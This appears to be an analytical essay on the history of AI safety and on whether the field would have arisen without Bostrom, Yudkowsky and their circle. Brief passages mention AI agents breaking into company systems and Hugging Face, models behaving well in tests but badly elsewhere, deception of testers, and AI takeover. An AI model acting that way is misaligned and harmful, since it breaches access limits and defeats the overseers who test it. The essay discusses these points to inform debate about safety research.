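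There were also other routes to abolition. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791 and won their freedom, and France abolished slavery in all its colonies in 1794. Quakers were behind much of the early campaigning in both Pennsylvania and Britain, so those two routes were not independent, and Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802. But the revolt in Saint-Domingue didn't depend on a British committee. Enslaved people had always known that slavery was wrong, but it took a long time to get their owners and rulers to act.

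A delay of several decades therefore seems more likely than MacAskill's strongest claim, that slavery might have lasted until today. Even so, the history of abolition shows that people can live beside an obvious harm for centuries without organizing against it. If Brown is right, the founding of a movement was the contingent step, as it seems to have been for AI risk in 2000. The comparison is weaker for the later stages. Slave owners could profit for a lifetime from harm to other people, while an AI company's executives would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, so they have a selfish reason to listen to warnings.

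### The dangers missing from the list

The delays in this table assume that only the first people to notice are missing from history:

| Case | First to notice, and how | Second route | Likely delay | Did action need visible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Rowland and Molina, after a talk about tracing air currents | Strong | 1 to 3 years | Not for the first bans, perhaps for the treaty |
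| Nuclear winter | Crutzen and Birks, after a journal's invitation | Strong | 2 to 5 years | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Pollack, after a student described her group's plans | Fairly strong | 1 to 2 years | No |
| Asteroid impact | The Alvarezes, while trying to time a layer of clay | Strong | 1 to 3 years | A harmless demonstration helped |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler, by working out what assemblers could do | Weak | Unknown | No harm appeared, and the worry faded |
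| Slavery | Enslaved people always; British campaigners organized in the 1780s | Disputed | Decades, perhaps more | Visible harm was not enough |

In the first four rows, individuals look easy to replace, partly because these were active research fields in which other scientists had the same instruments and could check a claim within months. AI risk had nothing like that in 2000, when it was closer to nanotechnology, and it became more like the first four cases only after deep learning took off. Those four also count as fewer than four independent examples, because Crutzen appears in two of them and work on the asteroid helped lead Turco's group to nuclear winter.

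A more serious problem is that the table includes only dangers that somebody noticed. Historians can't study the ones that nobody noticed, so recognition looks more inevitable than it is.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error could be. Suppose half of all dangers are easy to notice, and an average of 3 people would independently raise the alarm about each one. The other half are hard to notice, and the average is 0.3. By the formula for repeated discoveries, people notice 95% of the easy dangers and 26% of the hard ones, or about 60% overall. But 79% of the dangers recorded in history books are easy ones. A historian who judged from those alone would estimate that a typical danger has about an 80% chance of being noticed.

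Dangers that people noticed very late suggest what is missing when recognition is slow. The American engineer Thomas Midgley, who helped develop CFCs, had earlier introduced leaded gasoline, which went on sale in 1923. Several workers who made the additive died the following year, but officials let sales continue. In the 1950s, the geochemist Clair Patterson was trying to measure the age of the Earth when he found that outside lead kept contaminating his samples. He then showed how much lead people had added to the environment, and published his warning in 1965. The United States began to phase out leaded gasoline in the 1970s, about fifty years after the first deaths.

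A fairer sample would include harmful technologies regardless of how people discovered the harm, so that we could compare how long each discovery took. Lead and CFCs would both be included. For each, roughly four decades passed between the first sale and a scientist's public warning about the wider environment. The sample would still omit any harm that people haven't noticed yet.

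## What would have been different without the early start?

Suppose many AI researchers and several governments would have taken AI risk seriously by about 2025 even if Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their circle had gone into other work. The early community could still have influenced, for example, which dangers people discuss and whom governments consult. It also did some of the work on AI risk years before anyone else would have, and how much that helped depends on what people could do with the extra time.

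### Outsiders study the field

In spring 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University began to trace where the ideas behind AI safety came from and who was paying to spread them. They published their study in 2024 in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors, who thought that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science. The study therefore comes from critics, but much of what it describes is easy to check.

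*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) examines what funders paid for and finds a tightly connected set of communities. They recruited people and produced ideas in four areas: online communities, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Online, a reader of *Superintelligence* could find people to argue with on a web forum, then get advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, on finding a job in alignment. Forecasting included paid predictions of when AI models would reach particular test scores, and if a model beat the forecast, some people took that as a reason to spend more on safety. The prize competitions offered up to $1 million to share among the winners, and organizers increasingly held them at academic computer science conferences to bring the subject into the mainstream.

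Ahmed noticed that a growing number of people were entering the field without any connection to effective altruism. But they still had to pass through institutions that the older communities had shaped, so the founders' influence could last after they were no longer the majority. One reader of her account instead expected newcomers to soon outnumber the old guard and change the field's character, citing new interest from computer security specialists and even the British prime minister.

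*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) reports that government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that a field with one main donor became an international one. Investors also put about $268 million into safety startups. But the new money didn't always bring in new people. In 2024, the American safety institute made Paul Christiano, who had worked with the early community for years, its head of AI safety.

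### Which features were accidents?

The fear of losing control is probably the least accidental part of AI risk thinking. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds it in Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay, and Butler and Turing had expressed it earlier. Even without Bostrom, people would have worried about control if AI agents had started breaking into companies.

The stress on extinction owes more to Bostrom. He came to AI from the study of threats to human survival, and he thought extinction far worse than a disaster from which humanity recovers, because it would also prevent all future generations. A security engineer or a regulator has less reason to make that distinction. Without his influence, the statement of May 2023 might have warned of major disasters rather than extinction. Even among the 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, some objected to the usual story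 of an AI takeover.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) gives some idea of what researchers might have studied without the early start. They searched two large databases for papers on making AI safe, robust or aligned, added some influential papers from elsewhere, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800. The largest of their eight categories dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled or unusual data that make a system misclassify things. The smallest was undesirable behavior, which included work on whether a machine would let people correct it. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering.

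Their collection also gives a rough idea of the field without its founders. It might still have been large and useful, but mostly about problems other than the ones the founders worked on. The collection probably exaggerates the difference they made, because the search left out the forums where the early community published much of its work, and it probably picked up unrelated statistics papers, where "robust" is a common word.

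The vocabulary might also have been different. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the roots of alignment research to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. David Manheim imagines a history without them in *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, where companies promise to align a model with a customer's "brand voice" and sell safety as "variance control". This naming seems plausible because companies tend to name things after what customers buy.

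The choice of words could affect what engineers look for. Someone who wants to reduce variance looks for answers that differ from the usual ones, and would miss the problem with a model that always behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. "Alignment" prompts people to ask what the model is trying to do. But the word might have been adopted even without the early start, since Stuart Russell was writing about "value alignment" by 2014, when Yudkowsky was still better known for "Friendly AI".

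The ties to effective altruism seem the most accidental, since they owe so much to a shared office in Oxford. They brought money and recruits, but also some embarrassment. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the movement's causes, and that November his exchange collapsed in a fraud. Without effective altruism, companies and armies would still have tried to predict what AI could do, but it is hard to imagine them regularly asking experts for the probability of extinction. Another reader of Ahmed's account dismissed such elaborate forecasts as "epistemic theater".

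### The separation from AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as biased decisions and surveillance. According to Bo and colleagues, the field grew out of older work on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible harm. It would therefore have existed without the early community. Its two main conferences began in 2018, so by the time ChatGPT was released, it would have been the obvious field to take up worries about AI, and the study of loss of control might have become one of its branches.

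Instead there are two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had an AI model score the 3,536 whose full text they could get. One score measured how directly a paper addressed the other field, and the other how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They used the scores to sort the papers into four groups:

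| Group | What its papers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's concerns aside | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Acknowledge the other field but keep the two agendas apart | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Look for shared problems and are open about disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 32 |

The 95.4% share of disengaged papers doesn't measure hostility, since a paper on image recognition in bad weather, for example, has no particular reason to discuss biased hiring software. Fewer than 1% of the papers attacked the other field, and ethics papers were more likely to do so. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance.

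People who document harm that has already happened and people who try to anticipate it would probably have divided to some extent anyway, because they use different evidence and compete for the same funding and attention. But the division probably went further because AI safety developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem, which let them avoid academia's problems but perhaps lost them some of its strengths.

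In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose removing the boundary by counting research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They suspect that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, even though these researchers often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal and catastrophes from future systems as the real subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this matters because a field's boundaries affect who works together, what gets funded and which experts politicians hear. Their definition needs no new theory or discovery, so a field with wider boundaries could easily have formed if other people had started it.

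### Did the founders improve how people reason?

The 2026 forum exchange about a world without the founders was mostly about whether they had tied AI safety to careful reasoning, which is harder to observe. One side credited them with this, and a skeptic answered that members of many subcultures think themselves unusually virtuous. Someone then objected that some subcultures really have done good, and guessed that at least half of all groups with an explicit purpose advance it. This doesn't fully answer the skeptic, because a group can advance its purpose without reasoning any better than its rivals.

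Another participant suggested that the community had mainly attracted people who already cared about reasoning well, though it had also made some people more reasonable. If so, many members would have reasoned just as carefully without Yudkowsky, but perhaps about something other than AI. The same participant gave some of the credit to charity evaluators, who brought their own habits through effective altruism. Someone else worried that Yudkowsky's personal following mattered more than his advice on how to think.

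The community's record supports both sides. Its members took AI risk seriously long before most experts did, and they wrote out their arguments in enough detail for critics to find mistakes. They also helped start AI companies, which some of them now regret. Nobody has compared their judgment with that of a similar group, so the skeptic's advice to discount claims about it seems right. We can credit the founders more confidently for their written arguments, because anyone can examine them.

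### What a head start is worth

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeats a colleague's harsh remark that the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is only the value of having the information sooner. If someone else would have proved the theorem five years later, the medalist's contribution is that the world has it five years earlier. That may be worth little unless people can use the result immediately, or need it for further work that is itself important and urgent.

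We can write this as a formula. Let *v*(*t*) be the yearly benefit of already having something at time *t*. If it arrives at *t*₁ when it would otherwise have arrived at *t*₂, then:

Value of the head start = ∫ *v*(*t*) d*t*, from *t*₁ to *t*₂

An organization that could advise governments about advanced AI had little use for that ability in 2005 but a great deal in 2023. If another organization would have been just as capable by the start of 2023, the older one's head start was worth little for giving advice. The formula also assumes that the later version would have been the same as the earlier one. If the founders' vocabulary and institutions still influence the field, the founders' effect has lasted beyond the date when someone else would have started.

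Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) considered which kinds of work are worth doing early. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that another danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He also gives reasons to start early. A change of course helps more the sooner it comes, and people have longer to use skills and influence that they acquire early. An hour of recruiting might later produce a hundred hours of work. Some research also has to happen in stages, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start, though Ord was least sure about this reason.

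Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. But he thought most of the danger was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. ChatGPT came out eight years later, and expected dates soon moved closer, which makes waiting for a clearer view look riskier than it did then. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can know the date and that people should plan a portfolio of work that allows for this uncertainty.

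His distinction has held up fairly well. Much of the technical research at Yudkowsky's institute after 2013 was about idealized reasoning machines rather than trained neural networks, and it was of little direct use once chatbots arrived. But the early community had recruited people who could switch to studying neural networks.

### Would companies have learned from human preferences anyway?

One technical method from before ChatGPT had obvious practical uses. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach machines tasks that people can recognize but can't easily define or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watches two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and chooses the better one. A neural network then learns to predict a reward for each moment of behavior. If the predicted rewards add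 up to *R*₁ for the first clip and *R*₂ for the second, the probability that the person prefers the first is:

P(first clip preferred) = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the person's choices, while the robot learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can. Teaching the robot a new behavior such as the backflip took about an hour of a person's time. OpenAI later adapted this method for ChatGPT.

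Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for the worry that a machine's objective might not match what people want. They also cited more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human feedback, some from 2011 or before, and said their basic approach was the same as one Riad Akrour and colleagues published in 2012. The main contribution of Christiano's group was to make that approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks. The idea of learning from human feedback therefore didn't depend on fears about superintelligence.

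Companies also had a commercial reason to develop it, because a chatbot that insults customers is hard to sell. They could have partly solved this by training models on well-written sample conversations, and would probably have turned to human comparisons when that stopped being enough. But before ChatGPT, no company clearly turned to comparisons for commercial reasons alone. Shane Legg of DeepMind and two future founders of Anthropic co-wrote the 2017 paper. In Manheim's story, companies consider human comparisons too expensive and just block forbidden words.

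Without the early start, developers would most likely have applied the method to chatbots one to three years later. By Bostrom's rule, the early version was valuable mainly as a basis for later research, such as work on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors at a task. The early version also made chatbots more useful, which people who accuse the early community of speeding up AI count as a harm.

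### People who were ready

Even without the early community, companies would have hired some of the roughly 300 people doing technical AI safety research in 2022 to work on making products reliable and secure. Companies had much less commercial reason to study whether a model would deceive the people testing it, because before ChatGPT few customers had a model capable enough for that to matter. By 2026, when AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems, AI companies had good commercial reasons to pay for research on deception.

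If the technical field had started ten years later and grown at the same 21% a year, it would have been about 6.7 times smaller in 2022 (1.21¹⁰ ≈ 6.7), with roughly 45 people. But ChatGPT would have drawn newcomers to a younger field too. If the field had doubled every year from the end of 2022, it would have reached 600 people around September 2026, only a year after the real one did.

That is probably too optimistic, because beginners need experienced people to teach them, and 45 people can train only a limited number. But it does suggest that after a few years of rapid growth, the early start would affect researchers' experience more than their number.

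The organizations that drafted letters and advised governments are the hardest to explain by commercial motives. AI companies seldom pay lobbyists to tell a government that their product might cause a catastrophe. Universities and professional associations could have given advice, though the AI association's own 2023 letter was mild. A new group would have had little time to raise money, hire staff and gain officials' trust, because the Bletchley summit took place only eight months after the release of GPT-4.

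The existing groups seem to have affected what governments did. Ahmed points out that people in AI safety had long thought the American government should monitor computing power as it would a wartime resource. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, in its rules for the largest models. The order was much vaguer about discrimination and harm to workers, which Ahmed considers a loss. Without these groups, an order might have come later and given those harms more attention.

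A delay of a year or two would have mattered more here than for preference learning, because governments used the advice immediately. With a two-year delay, the British and American institutes for testing AI would have opened in late 2025, about eight months before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

### Did starting early do harm?

Some critics think the early start left people with too narrow an idea of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the emphasis on extinction may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons and make the public believe that safety is about nothing else. People who doubt the predictions of extinction may then resist even useful safety measures. Ahmed worries about an "epistemic monoculture", in which one set of ideas crowds out the rest. After a coalition of Chinese and American groups and individuals proposed in 2023 that companies spend up to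 30% of their research budgets on AI safety, Ahmed asked whether problems that researchers had already documented, such as discriminatory hiring tools, would then seem less urgent.

A participant in the 2026 exchange suggested that language models may have learned to expect conflict between humans and machines from their training text, which includes the early community's many pages on the subject. Someone replied that an AI able to wipe out humanity would pursue its goals regardless of what it had read. The worry is more plausible for current models than for that kind of AI. But without the early community, current models would have learned about AI from robot films and novels, which often depict the same conflict.

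The best reply to the critics is that nobody was offering a broader field in 2000. AI researchers mostly ignored the danger, and the main AI ethics conferences didn't begin until 2018. The narrow framing has also widened since then. Bo and colleagues describe how safety researchers responded to criticism by taking up governance and the safety of whole systems, including the people and organizations around a model. A broad field might also have neglected the founders' concern about losing control of AI. In the review of 383 papers, research on undesirable behavior was the rarest kind. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose judging every project on its merits, but that doesn't ensure that anyone will propose a project about losing control.

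The hostility probably delayed acceptance of AI risk among machine-learning researchers, and the quarrel with AI ethics researchers continues. This damage still seems smaller than the benefit of having experienced people available in 2023. Researchers who had dismissed the subject because of who was promoting it could change their minds in a few months, as several did that year. But it takes years to train someone to test an advanced AI system, and the British government was trying to hire such people immediately.
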